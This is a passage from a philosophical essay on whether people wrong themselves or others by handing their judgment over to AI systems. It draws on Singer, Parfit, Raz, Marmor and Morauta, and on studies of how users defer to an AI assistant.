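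Even if the idea is right, it hardly applies to delegators, because safer surgery and fairer criminal sentences are very strong reasons to delegate, far from trivial. People also do not have to use their inalienable rights. A citizen cannot sell her vote, but she may choose never to cast it. An inalienable right to one's own judgment might likewise forbid others to buy or destroy that judgment but leave its owner free to let it go to waste.

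### Owing it to oneself

If nobody else took a delegator's judgment away, she might still have wronged herself by letting it go. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that the very idea of owing something to oneself is incoherent. His argument has three premises:

1. If one person owes another a duty, the other has a right against her.
2. Anyone who has a right can give it up and so release the other person from the duty.
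3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

If I owed myself five dollars, I would have a right to the money and could cancel the debt whenever I liked, so the debt would not bind me. Thomas Hobbes made the same point about a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him: "he is free, that can be free when he will". Likewise, if a person owed it to herself to stay in practice at making judgments, she could release herself from that duty each time she asked a machine to decide.

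Kantians usually answer that not every duty can be cancelled like a debt. On their view, a duty to respect oneself comes from being a person, and nobody can stop being a person at will. Muñoz objects that duties of this kind are more like moral advice, since nobody can demand that we comply or force us to. Even if "duty" is the right word, a duty that gives nobody the standing to demand anything is hard to tell apart from an undirected one, so the delegator who breached it would have done wrong without wronging anyone.

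Paul Schofield keeps closer to the ordinary idea of a duty, holding that a person can make demands on herself from different points in her life. A young smoker owes it to herself not to cause her own lung cancer, because she could fairly demand this from the standpoint of the later sufferer, and she cannot yet take up that standpoint to waive the duty. Similarly, a woman who hands over her decisions at thirty-five may want at seventy to decide for herself where to live, and find that she no longer knows how to think it through. Baehni (2023), reviewing Schofield's book, considers him the first to offer a compelling way out of Singer's argument. Muñoz thinks that Schofield's view forbids too much. It would seem to rule out having one's wisdom teeth removed, since the patient who will be groggy an hour from now has not agreed to it. Schofield might reply that she will be glad of it later, but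 that reply could also excuse many delegators, who would be glad of their choice if it had brought them thirty-five years of better decisions.

Muñoz rejects Singer's third premise. He argues that a duty to oneself binds until one cancels it, just as a prisoner whose ropes would fall off at the slightest movement is still tied up until she moves. He concedes that such a duty gives no reason to comply, because deciding to act against it cancels it. It would have more force if some decisions failed to cancel it. *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) argues that a release from such a duty counts only if it is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Yuliya Kanygina in which Linda, a diabetic who knows the risks, craves cake and tells herself that a piece or two can do no harm. The guilt she feels afterwards seems appropriate.

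On this last view, a delegator can wrong herself, but only by delegating carelessly. Even then, she would have no complaint against anyone else. Still, both this view and the ordinary requirement that consent be informed make it important to know how carefully people delegate.

### From single delegations to the total loss

A person can agree to each of many things without agreeing to their combined effect. A patient might have thirty scans in ten years and agree each time to a dose of radiation too small to worry about. If nobody mentioned the cumulative dose, she has not consented to it. A smoker who has read the warning on every packet has less of an excuse, because she knew what continued smoking could do to her.

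Muñoz discusses Hobbes's dictum, which resembles a principle in the logic of permission: if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is already permissible (◊◊p → ◊p, where ◊ means "it is permissible that"). Muñoz's counterexample is a neighbour's bicycle. I may ask Carol to lend it to me, and I may ride it once she agrees, but I may not ride it before she agrees. So a series of steps, each permissible once the previous one has been taken, can lead to an outcome that was impermissible at the start. We therefore cannot infer that the outcome of the handover is innocent from the innocence of every step, though the example does not prove that the handover ends in an outcome of this kind.

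Delegators could be better informed than the patient, because nobody deceives them and the decline takes decades. But even a delegator who foresees the whole decline does not choose it, since judgment will survive or die out whatever she does. She may gladly hand over her own pension decisions while hoping that other people go on making theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Kant used the *volenti* maxim to argue that only the united will of a people can make its laws. On this view, when everyone decides the same thing for everyone, nobody has a decision imposed on him by others. A unanimous and well-informed vote to give up judging might therefore count as every voter's consent to the total loss, but millions of people separately doing what is convenient have not given that consent.

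People may not notice how much they have come to rely on advice. Oberman (2026) observes in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that someone can be free to ignore advice in any single exchange, while reliance can build up over the whole relationship without feeling like a loss.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how people delegate, drawn from about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Since transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, they mostly measured the *potential* for such distortion. They rate the potential for distorted value judgments as mild when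 a user occasionally asks what the assistant thinks about a moral matter, and as severe when she systematically leaves moral judgment to it.

An AI model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human rater's. Anthropic, in its own summary of the research, gives the rates of severe potential as about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

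The users usually took an active part. They asked the assistant what they should do, whether they were in the wrong, and what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic describes people as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Sharma and colleagues also found that in 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted on the assistant's output against their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. Some users said "it wasn't me" about such messages.

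The user ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where there were signs that users had actually made value judgments or taken actions that were not their own. It was above average where there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. The prevalence of moderate or severe potential rose over the period. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, but one possible reason is that the mix of people who leave ratings changed.

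These results show that satisfaction at the moment of delegating is poor evidence of considered consent, since some people regret what they were happy to hand over. They do not show how often people delegate after careful thought, because the researchers saw only single conversations and interviewed nobody. A woman who had thought hard about when to trust the assistant, and decided she should usually follow its advice, might look much the same in a transcript as a woman who had never thought about it. The researchers also did not try to measure the loss of ability. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deference nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The regret they found often came with bad results, such as a damaged relationship, but users also regretted sending words that did not feel like their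 own. In the peaceful handover the advice is good, which would remove regret over bad results but not regret over words that did not feel like the user's own.

### A million small contributions

If consent fails for at least some people, they still have to say who wronged them, and every delegator can reply that her own part made no noticeable difference. The best-known discussion of this excuse is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that in the "Bad Old Days" a thousand torturers each had one victim. Each torturer turned the switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments.

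If severe pain scores 10 points and each turn adds 0.01, a torturer using the old method added 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 points to one man's pain. Under the new method, he adds 0.01 points to the pain of each of a thousand men, also 10 in total. The victims suffer exactly as before, but as the New Statesman pointed out, a prosecutor can no longer charge any torturer with making any victim's life perceptibly worse.

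Parfit thought that the torturers act wrongly, because an act with imperceptible effects can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm. Another possible explanation is that each torturer does 10 points of harm, spread thinly. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) discusses a case that helps to separate the two explanations. A thousand people are about to suffer 9.99 points of pain from natural causes, and a single torturer adds the last 0.01 to each. In the first printing of his book, Parfit indicated that this man acts wrongly. If so, the reason can't be that he belongs to a group of torturers. This matters for a delegator who says that judgment was dying out anyway.

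Suppose a country has a million adults who can all judge, and each one's ability depends partly on having other people to argue with and learn from. Full ability scores 100, and whenever one adult stops judging, everyone's score falls by 0.0001, which is too little for anyone to detect. After all million have stopped, everyone's score is zero, and each of them has taken away 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 points in total, as much as one person's whole ability to judge.

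If 990,000 of these people knowingly accept the loss, only the other 10,000 can complain of it. Each delegator causes those 10,000 a combined loss of 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 point, although each of them still loses 99 points in total.

In reality the decline would be less even. A practice might survive with a few thousand good judges and collapse when the last school that trains them closes. Most delegations would then do no damage, and a few would do a great deal. If nobody can tell which ones are harmful, and each of the million is equally likely to cause the collapse, then each carries a one-in-a-million risk of taking 100 points from each of a million people. The expected loss is again 100 points. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's framework does. Here it at least avoids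 the question of whether a loss too small to notice is a loss at all.

So "I made no difference" is a bad excuse for delegating, but only someone who has apparently breached a duty needs an excuse. The torturers' victims already had a right not to be hurt, and Parfit's argument shows why the torturers still violate that right when they divide up the work. The delegators' neighbours have not yet shown that they had a right to anyone's continued judging. Another of Parfit's examples is closer to their situation. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people could each pour a pint of water into a cart that will share it out among the men. Each pint would give each man perhaps one extra drop. A delegator is more like someone who keeps her pint than a torturer who presses a button. People do have a duty to help the wounded men, because the need is desperate and giving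 up a pint is a small sacrifice. In the peaceful handover, nobody's need is that desperate, and continuing to judge could require a great sacrifice from a delegator or seriously harm her patients.

Unlike the thousand button presses, which produce only pain, the million delegations also save lives through better decisions. Any verdict on the delegations as a set has to count both the lives saved and the loss of judgment.

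### Who would owe the duty

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a more general reason to doubt that there can be a wrong without an identifiable wrongdoer. She argues that a right must be claimable, which means we must be able to say who has the corresponding duty. A right not to be assaulted easily meets this condition, since everybody has the duty and the victim knows whom to accuse. It is harder to meet for rights to goods and services, such as food or medical care. Until institutions have divided up the work of providing food, a hungry woman cannot point to any particular person who has failed her, so on this view, saying that she already has a right to it expresses a hope.

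A right to the survival of human judgment looks even worse by this standard. *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* (2013) argues that O'Neill's test is too narrow, because claiming a right takes more than knowing who has the duty, and that the test's most natural target is therefore abstract rights. This right is so abstract that someone who claimed it would have to say whether her fellow citizens owed her an hour's deliberation a week, a term on a jury, or a career in medicine.

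Defenders of rights to food and medical care reply to O'Neill that the right comes before the duties. The hungry woman's right is the reason for setting up an institution to feed her, so she must have it before anyone assigns the duties. Similarly, in Raz's example, a child has a right to education before we have settled who must provide it. But this reply risks counting any important human interest as a right. Cruft, in *Human rights as rights*, describes the temptation to stretch the term "human rights" to cover weighty considerations that are not rights, and gives reasons for resisting it.

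The reply works best where somebody could perform the duty once it was assigned. Any of several agencies could feed the woman, and a state could assign schools and universities the duty to teach people to judge, even if nobody has that duty now. A duty to keep the whole practice of judging alive is different, because the state could assign it only by making unwilling people judge. Jury service does this for a week or two at a time, but keeping the practice alive in the handover case would require something closer to conscription.

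Firms and states are better candidates for the wrongdoer than individual delegators, because they can foresee how much people will delegate in total and can influence it. A user knows that she asked an assistant whether to leave her husband, while Anthropic could estimate how often people hand over decisions of this kind across 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic also influences how the assistant responds, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users to prompt reflection. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. States decide what schools must teach and whether doctors must show that they can work unaided.

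Many experts would place responsibility there too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. It defines responsibility for a risk as a combination of the obligation to address it, the capability to do so, and causal influence over the harm. For nearly all of the 24 risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. The researchers also warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many parties ends up with none of them. Responsibility could be lost this way among firms as well as among delegators. A company that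 makes its users think for themselves may lose them to one that doesn't, especially if users prefer being told what to do, as the ratings of Claude suggest they sometimes do. This is a reason to give the main responsibility to states, which can hold every company to the same rule.

The survey measured opinions about who should deal with risks, which do not settle whether anyone owes a duty to a particular person. A city council may foresee that its last theatre will close, and be able to save it cheaply, without owing anybody a theatre. If there was a duty, we can tell whom to blame by asking who foresaw the loss and could have prevented it, but foresight and control do not by themselves create a duty.

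They do make one directed duty plausible. Suppose a firm learns from its records that its customers are losing an ability that many of them would want to keep, and says nothing. It has treated them as the hospital treated the patient with thirty scans. Each customer can complain that the firm let her agree to small steps when only the firm could see where they led. Her consent is therefore defective, and she knows whom to blame. But the firm can discharge this duty by telling customers what it knows. Delegators who understand the warning and carry on have no complaint against the firm, though the holdouts may have a complaint against them.

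## Whether anyone has a right that others keep judging

A holdout near the end of the second generation might be a seventy-year-old woman who used to sit on a hospital's ethics committee and can still work through a hard case as well as she ever could. The committee stopped meeting years ago because nobody brought it any cases. When she tells her friends that the town was wrong to close its old bridge, they say it is an interesting thought and ask the AI system, which gives a better answer than any of them would have. Nobody has lied to her or forbidden her to do anything. The people around her who delegated their judgment may have known exactly where their choices were leading, but their consent waived only their own claims. She never consented, and she thinks they owed it to her to keep judging.

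### What she has lost

Philosophers have for several decades discussed a similar complaint, made by people whose language or culture is dying because others have stopped taking part in it. They usually begin with the kind of good at stake. In *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, Marmor (2001) distinguishes collective, public and common goods. A collective good, such as national security, takes many people acting together to produce. A public good is one that many people can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else, such as the light from a street lamp, which a single householder could put up. A common good is one that people can enjoy only together, such as the conviviality of a party, which a host cannot provide without guests. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls goods of this last kind participatory, which is a clearer name because the good consists in taking part.

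Human judgment supplied collective, public and participatory goods. Sound verdicts and diagnoses were collective goods, since it took courts and hospitals full of people to produce them, but each patient could benefit separately. In the handover, AI systems supply them instead. A general habit of weighing evidence is a public good, since it also benefits people who never join an argument. The holdout misses a participatory good, which consists of putting a case to people who might be moved by it, hearing their objections, reaching a decision with them, and answering for it afterwards. Someone who reads a transcript of a jury's deliberations learns everything the jurors said but has not deliberated. Some judgments don't require other people, though. The holdout can still decide alone whether to have her knee replaced, so the delegators have taken nothing from her in that respect.

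She could also argue with the AI system, and might enjoy that more than arguing with the ethics committee. Whether that would replace what she has lost depends partly on whether the system judges or only reckons. Even if it judges, it does not need her opinion to reach its answer, and they do not decide together. Similarly, a chess player whose club has closed can improve by playing a program every night, but she has still lost the club.

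The size of the loss also depends on how many people still exercise judgment. In a country of a million adults, ten thousand holdouts could deliberate with one another and would mainly lack decisions that matter. The few who are left later have nobody to deliberate with.

### The argument against a right

Applied to the holdout, the usual argument against a right to a participatory good runs as follows:

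1. The good she has lost exists only while enough other people take part in it.
2. A right to a good puts others under duties that secure it, so a right to this good would oblige others to take part.
3. Such a duty is either unjustified or impossible.
4. So she has no right to the good.

The first premise follows from the definition of a participatory good. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, and writers who accept it have quite different reasons.

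Raz bases rights on interests weighty enough to put others under a duty. In an essay in Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984), he considers the good of living in a prosperous, tolerant and cultured society. He calls this a collective good, by which he means a benefit that nobody can hand out or withhold. Every inhabitant has an interest in it, but maintaining it constrains the lives of most of the population, and Raz finds it hard to imagine that one person's interest could justify that. He is inclined to think that governments have a duty to pursue such goods, but that this duty rests on the interests of all the inhabitants together. So the holdout's government might have a duty to preserve human judgment, and fail in it, without giving her a complaint of her own.

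This argument depends on how heavy the burden would be. It might be light if the holdout needed only people to deliberate with. In a country of a million adults, if each served on a jury for two weeks once in fifty years, there would be enough jurors for more than 1,600 two-week juries of twelve every year. But two weeks in a lifetime would not maintain anyone's judgment, and the training that would do so is a much larger demand. The verdicts would also have to bind somebody, and an innocent man whom a jury wrongly convicts has a much stronger objection than a holdout who has nobody to deliberate with. If the juries heard only invented cases, nobody would suffer, but the jurors would not be responsible for any real outcome, and the holdout would get back only part of what she lost.

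The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different problem in *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987). For someone to have a right to a good, he argued, her interest in it, considered on its own, must be important enough to bind others. But a communal good, his name for a participatory one, has worth only to the members of the group considered together. In a passage that Collins quotes in *A Human Right to Relationships?*, Waldron explains that each guest's enjoyment of a party makes sense only by reference to the others' enjoyment, and theirs only by reference to his. On this view, no separate portion of a jury's deliberation belongs to the holdout, so a right of hers would have nothing to protect.

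Marmor replies that Waldron confuses what has a property with who benefits from it. Conviviality is a property of the party, but it is good for the guests. A thing can be good for someone as an individual even if she cannot enjoy it alone. The holdout's case supports Marmor. She misses the practice and the delegators do not, so the loss is hers, even though she could never have had the good by herself.

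Réaume thinks that a duty to take part would be too onerous, and that parts of it could not be a duty at all. A right to live in a cultured society would require other people to take a genuine interest in the arts, which would mean, in a phrase Marmor quotes, "the compulsion of that which cannot be compelled". Similarly, an official can force a delegator to sit on a jury but cannot make him care about the case.

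Marmor doubts this. He says that parents may have a duty to love their children even though nobody can enforce it, so a duty need not be enforceable. He grants that friendship loses its value when it comes from duty, but thinks that this is true of few other goods. Schools, for example, pass on a good deal of culture to children who would rather not be there.

Morauta's *Rights and Participatory Goods* (2005) offers a more detailed counterexample. Stephen plays the trumpet in a jazz trio with an improvisation session scheduled for the evening. He is worn out, he would have to use a borrowed trumpet, and he would stay at home if he had no obligations to the other players and the record label. He goes, and the session is a success, with the players borrowing from and responding to one another as usual. Stephen played only because he had a duty to, so in one natural sense he did not take part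 voluntarily. Yet the three did improvise together, and their improvising was a participatory good.

Judging seems closer to jazz than to friendship. A friend's hospital visit means less if he comes only because he must, but an objection to your argument is no worse if someone makes it reluctantly. Demanding judgment as a right need not spoil it either. In another passage that Collins quotes, Waldron wrote that standing on one's rights announces "an opening of hostilities". That is a good reason not to demand affection, but the two sides in a lawsuit are already hostile and still have to answer each other's reasons.

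Marmor's own objection is moral. He argues that people can enjoy a common good only among others who share the values that make it good. A right to it would therefore oblige other people to value certain things. He thinks nobody should have such a duty, because choosing what to value is a large part of what makes an adult the person she is. He does not object to duties to *do* valuable things, even when the person who has the duty sees no value in them. The holdout could therefore reply that her neighbours may think what they like of jury service, as long as they turn up and do it properly, as Stephen did.

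That would be a good answer if the AI systems did not exist. A delegator on the holdout's jury knows that a system could assess the same case and is at least as likely as he is to be right. If he weighs everything honestly, he will give its verdict at least as much weight as his own impression, and he will adopt its view where the system is clearly better. To give the holdout what she wants, he would have to ignore the system and decide for himself. He has little reason to do that unless he sees some value in people deciding for themselves, so she is asking him to share her values after all. A court could keep the system's assessment from the jury, as it does with some other evidence. The jurors would then have to deliberate, but the accused would get a less reliable verdict.

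### Rights that an activity happen, and rights to join in

Morauta thinks the general argument fails, in part because it considers too few interests. In his example, a mother caring for a severely disabled child has a right to financial support from the government. Her own interest might not justify the expense, but hers and the child's together do, and the right is still hers. Raz similarly argues in *Rights and Politics* that a citizen's right to vote gets much of its force from the good of living under a democratic government, which also benefits young children, who have no vote. So the holdout can appeal to other people's interests as well as her own loneliness, including those of defendants who want a human decision, children who will need teachers, and people who like living where others argue things out.

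This may not help her much. The interests on the other side also count, including those of everyone who benefits from the systems' better decisions. And the more the duty is justified by other people's interests, the less it looks like one owed to her. The mother in Morauta's example bears a heavy burden of her own. If people ought to keep judging mainly because children need teachers, then the children are the ones who can complain when nobody teaches them.

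An *actualization right*, in Morauta's terminology, is a right that a joint activity actually take place. If the holdout had one, some delegators would have a duty to judge with her. Morauta argues that such rights are possible, since another member of the trio could have a right that Stephen play. Whether anyone has one in a particular case depends on how strong the interests are and on how widespread and onerous the duties would be. Morauta doubts that the interest in speaking one's native language is strong enough. The holdout's interest would probably have to be stronger still, because third parties could get a worse decision if her neighbours judged.

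Stephen had commitments to the trio, and a holdout does have a claim against a delegator who has made a similar commitment. Suppose five doctors set up a practice on the understanding that they will talk through every difficult case together, and four of them start forwarding the system's advice without reading it. The fifth can fairly say they have let her down. Marmor similarly argues that nobody can demand friendship, but that friends have claims on each other. These claims last only as long as the commitment. The four doctors can end theirs by giving notice, and no set of such promises creates a right that human judgment survive.

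The holdout may also have claims that only look like claims that others keep judging. Morauta distinguishes a duty to speak to someone in her native language because it is her native language from a duty to speak it for some other reason, such as that the two people share no other language. Similarly, a man who wants to sell a house he co-owns with the holdout may owe her his reasons and a hearing for hers. He owes her a fair discussion of the house, and would owe it even if people everywhere else were still exercising judgment.

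Apart from such cases, an actualization right would give the holdout remarkable power over other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes a hypothetical person who alone has a right that the whole nation govern itself. The other citizens would be self-governing because this person was entitled to it, whether or not they were entitled to it themselves, and this person would have a say over their lives that they lacked. The holdout could reply that every adult has the same right and that the delegators choose not to use theirs. Everyone would then be formally equal, but any single adult could still require all the others to continue a practice they wanted to leave.

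Scanlon's test seems more favourable to the holdout, the person who still exercises judgment after everyone else has stopped, because it would weigh her having no one to reason with against a delegator's having to spend part of his life on work that a machine would do better. But a patient who may die of the delegator's mistake has a stronger objection than either the holdout or the delegator. The comparison would be closer if the duty covered only harmless matters, such as arguing about a bridge a few evenings a year. That is not much to ask, but neither is a weekly game of chess, and a lonely widower has no right that his neighbour play. The holdout's need may be greater than the widower's, because she cannot look for another partner, but that does not settle which of a million neighbours has to meet it.

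Collins faces the same difficulty with people who have no close relationships, and concludes that nobody in particular owes them friendship. She proposes a weaker right to consideration. Each of us should examine why we are drawn to some people and not to others, and be ready to revise our reasons if they leave someone alone whom we could have befriended. Before a delegator turns down the holdout's invitation, he might likewise owe her some thought about whether he stopped judging for a good reason or only because everyone else did. This duty would be odd in this case, since he could fulfil it only by judging. It might also not help her. Collins admits that some people could still be alone even if everyone fulfilled the duty of consideration, and the delegators could likewise all consider the holdout's invitation and still refuse it.

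Morauta uses his other kind of right to challenge the second premise, because such a right obliges nobody to take part. A *conditional right* is a right to join in an activity if enough other people choose to do it, and to stay out if one prefers. For example, John's right to marry puts no one under a duty to marry him, but others may not stop him if he finds someone willing. Réaume had set such rights aside as ordinary rights of individuals, not rights to the participatory good itself. Morauta thinks it natural to call them rights to that good but thinks the wording matters little, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

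Holdouts surely have a conditional right to judge together with others who are willing. Neither the state nor a company may prevent them from meeting, arguing, and deciding matters that are theirs to decide, such as how to run a club or what to do with money they have pooled. This right does not entitle them to decide about a stranger's surgery. It is also of little use to someone who has no willing partners, just as the right to marry is of little use to someone nobody will marry.

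Goemans (2018), in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, distinguishes threshold actions, which are necessary for a good to exist, from surplus actions, which add to a good that would exist without them. Goemans sides with Réaume about threshold actions and with Morauta about surplus ones. If forty people meet every month to argue over hard cases, an individual might on this view have a claim to the participation of a member the meetings could continue without, but not to that of the members without whom they would end. By the end of the second generation, nearly everyone who still judges is needed to keep the practice going, so the holdout would have no individual right to the participation she needs most.

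### Claims to a practice that still exists

Marmor denies that anyone has a right to a common good but allows some rights once the good exists, including a right to a fair share and a right not to be shut out, since exclusion implies that people are inferior. For example, he thinks people have no right to political power as such but may have a right to an equal part in it where it exists. Suppose the state still keeps three hundred jury places a year for people who want them. The holdout is entitled to the same chance of a place as anyone else, and a rule that barred people who refuse AI advice in their own lives would wrong her. But delegators who stop turning up do not shut her out, and they leave her a fair share of whatever remains, even if nothing does.

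A holdout who still wants to exercise judgment would get more use out of a claim to the means of keeping the practice going than out of a claim that others keep judging. Marmor accepts, for the sake of argument, that an ethnic minority can have a right to the material conditions its culture needs to hold its own against the majority's. Such a right would require the majority to provide resources, but not to share the minority's values. For holdouts, the equivalent would be schools that still teach people to weigh hard cases, and forums where they can meet and make decisions.

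Language rights show where this comparison is weak. Patten, in *The Justification of Minority Language Rights*, finds two kinds of right fairly easy to justify. One protects people from interference when they speak their own language in private, and the other helps people who do not understand the state's language, for example by giving a defendant an interpreter. The holdout can claim the equivalent of the first but not the second, because she understands the systems' advice and would simply rather not use it. She is more like a fluent bilingual who wants the state to promote her first language. For Patten, this claim requires a complaint about the speakers' own interests that is strong enough to override the state's reasons for using a single language, such as efficiency and a shared public debate. A state that runs its hospitals on AI advice has a stronger reason than efficiency, since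 the advice saves lives. Patten also describes impersonal complaints, which people make on behalf of their society, humanity, or even the universe. The holdout may well have one, but in Patten's scheme only a personal complaint can amount to a right.

The claim to schools may be more secure if it rests on an ordinary right to a share of resources. Preda argues in *Group rights and shared interests* that when a minority demands schooling in its language, the demand is a set of individual claims to such a share. If every family has a right to an equal share of the education budget, holdouts can pool their shares to pay for a school that teaches judgment. They would need enough families, but no special right to judgment. Ten thousand holdouts could probably fill several schools, but thirty could not fill one, and if their school closed for lack of pupils, nobody would have denied them their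 share.

Numbers matter in another way if the right belongs to the holdouts as a group. Waldron, in *Taking Group Rights Carefully*, sees no logical difficulty in group rights, and on Raz's account the members' interests can together justify a duty that no single member's interest would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city's pedestrians, who might jointly have a right to a network of safe walkways that none of them could demand alone. Ten thousand holdouts might have such a right to a public forum, and Goemans's argument for letting groups sue over minority languages suggests they could sue for it. But the group still could not claim the delegators' participation. The group rights that Réaume defends hold against outsiders, who must not interfere and may have to contribute resources, but need not join in. If the group consists of everyone who can judge, the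 delegators belong to it and would jointly hold a right against themselves, which, as Preda explains, makes no sense. If it consists only of the holdouts, the delegators are outsiders, so they need not join in. We could avoid the contradiction by treating the group as an entity separate from its members, but it would then be demanding that people share its values so that it could survive, and Marmor rejects demands of that kind.

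The claims to a fair share, to schools and to forums all presuppose a practice that some people still carry on. Marmor accepts the consequence when he concludes that, under present circumstances, nobody has a right to Yiddish culture. He describes Yiddish language and culture as almost extinct, and says that no distinct minority in any liberal country practises the culture, as opposed to merely speaking the language. Hasidic families who bring up their children in Yiddish might dispute this. But if he is right, there is no community whose material conditions a state could secure. A right to Yiddish could then only be a right to the culture itself, and other people would have a duty to take up the culture and value it.

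By the same reasoning, the holdout's claims shrink as her loss grows. In the first generation she can demand schools, forums and a fair chance at whatever jury places remain. Once she is the last person in town who wants them, she can demand little more than that nobody stop her. This seems perverse, since she needs help most when she is least entitled to it, but it suggests looking for a wrong earlier, when her claims were stronger. If the state closed the last school that taught judgment while ten thousand people still wanted it and their share of the budget would have paid for it, the state wronged those people, possibly including her. If the school closed because parents had stopped sending their children, she has lost something that mattered greatly to her, but it is hard to name anyone who wronged her.

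## Whether human judgment is valuable in itself

On the impersonal view of the handover, the end of human judgment makes the world worse even if it leaves no one worse off. A holdout who cannot name anyone who wronged her may still think that something terrible has happened, and that it would have been just as terrible if she had died the year before and no one who minded was left.

The view requires human judgment to have final value, meaning value for its own sake and not for its results. In the peaceful handover, human judgment is no longer useful, because AI systems supply the verdicts and diagnoses that once required it. The loss need not be very large, though. A change can make the world worse in one respect and better overall, as when a reservoir floods a fine old village but gives a city clean water.

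### Mill's automatons

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases, and even say prayers. He thinks it would be "a considerable loss" to exchange even the men and women of his own day for them, though he calls those people starved specimens of what nature can produce. Mill's case is more extreme than the handover, because his automatons replace people altogether, but the sentences just before it fit the successors well. Mill writes there that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life for him might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using any judgment of his own, and asks what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being."

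The title of Mill's chapter calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. He says that people who live by custom lack one of the principal ingredients of happiness, and that a person who develops her individuality becomes more valuable to herself. He also writes of a person's worth as a human being, which sounds different from how well her life goes for her, and he describes people who have developed their faculties as noble and beautiful to contemplate, as one might praise a painting. But if he is right that individuality is part of well-being, a successor who never judges is worse off, however healthy and content she is, so the loss is bad for somebody.

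Mill may have believed both things. He was also writing mainly about how people run their own lives, and he thought that the more of their conduct they decide for themselves, the more they exercise their faculties. A successor who chooses her friends and her music still makes some of her own decisions. To find out whether the handover destroys anything of value apart from people's well-being, we need a case in which their well-being stays the same.

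### Moore's isolation test

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a suitable test in 1903. To find out whether something is good in itself, we imagine it existing alone, without its usual causes and effects, and ask whether its existence would be good. Henry Sidgwick, an older utilitarian, had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore replied by imagining two worlds in which no one has ever lived or ever could. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could produce nothing better. Later in the same book, however, he agreed with Sidgwick that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty.

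Judgment cannot exist without someone to do the judging, but we can compare two worlds that differ in little besides whether people exercise it. In one, the inhabitants settle their own hard questions, while in the other they follow a system's advice. Every decision turns out the same. If judging makes people's lives go better, the inhabitants of the second world have closer friendships to make up for it. Some people will still feel that the first world is better, while others will lose that feeling once the friendships are added. Moore's method cannot settle the disagreement, because he held that what is good in itself cannot be directly proved.

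Moore warned against mistaking something we cannot do without for something good in itself. His example was freedom, which he thought had no value of its own, though perhaps nothing very good could exist without it. We could make the same mistake about judgment. People have always needed it to stay alive, so a world without it may look dangerous even after we have stipulated that it is safe.

Moore also held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 10 by itself, and twelve people deliberating to no purpose is worth 1. A correct verdict that they reach by deliberating might be worth 15. Replacing them with a machine that gives the same verdict would then lose 5 in value, although their deliberation alone is worth only 1. Moore thought that knowledge contributes value in this way. He imagined a universe in which someone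 spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it unreal, and considered it greatly inferior to one in which the person's beliefs are true.

Judgment may be valuable in the same way, as part of a friendship in which two people talk each other out of mistakes, or of a town that governs itself. The isolation test would then understate what the handover destroys. But Moore ranked personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty highest, and both survive the handover. Affection might become thinner, since we love people partly for how they think.

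### A duty to a painting

If human judgment has final value, we still need to ask what anyone must do about it. In his essay in Frey's collection, Raz imagines that he owns a Van Gogh painting. He has a right to destroy it. He has reasons not to, since he could sell it for a large sum and many people would enjoy seeing it, but nobody has a right that he preserve it. Raz thinks he still has a duty to preserve it. To destroy it and deny the duty would be "to do violence to art", and would show that he was blind to one of the values that give life meaning. The duty is undirected, meaning that it is owed to no one, and it binds even people who take no interest in art.

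Raz uses friendship to explain how such a duty can arise. He assumes that friends have a duty to compensate each other even for harm that was nobody's fault. The benefit to the injured friend is only part of the reason, since otherwise everyone would owe the same to everyone else. The rest is that compensation expresses concern, and friendship partly consists in expressing concern. Similarly, preserving a great painting expresses respect for art.

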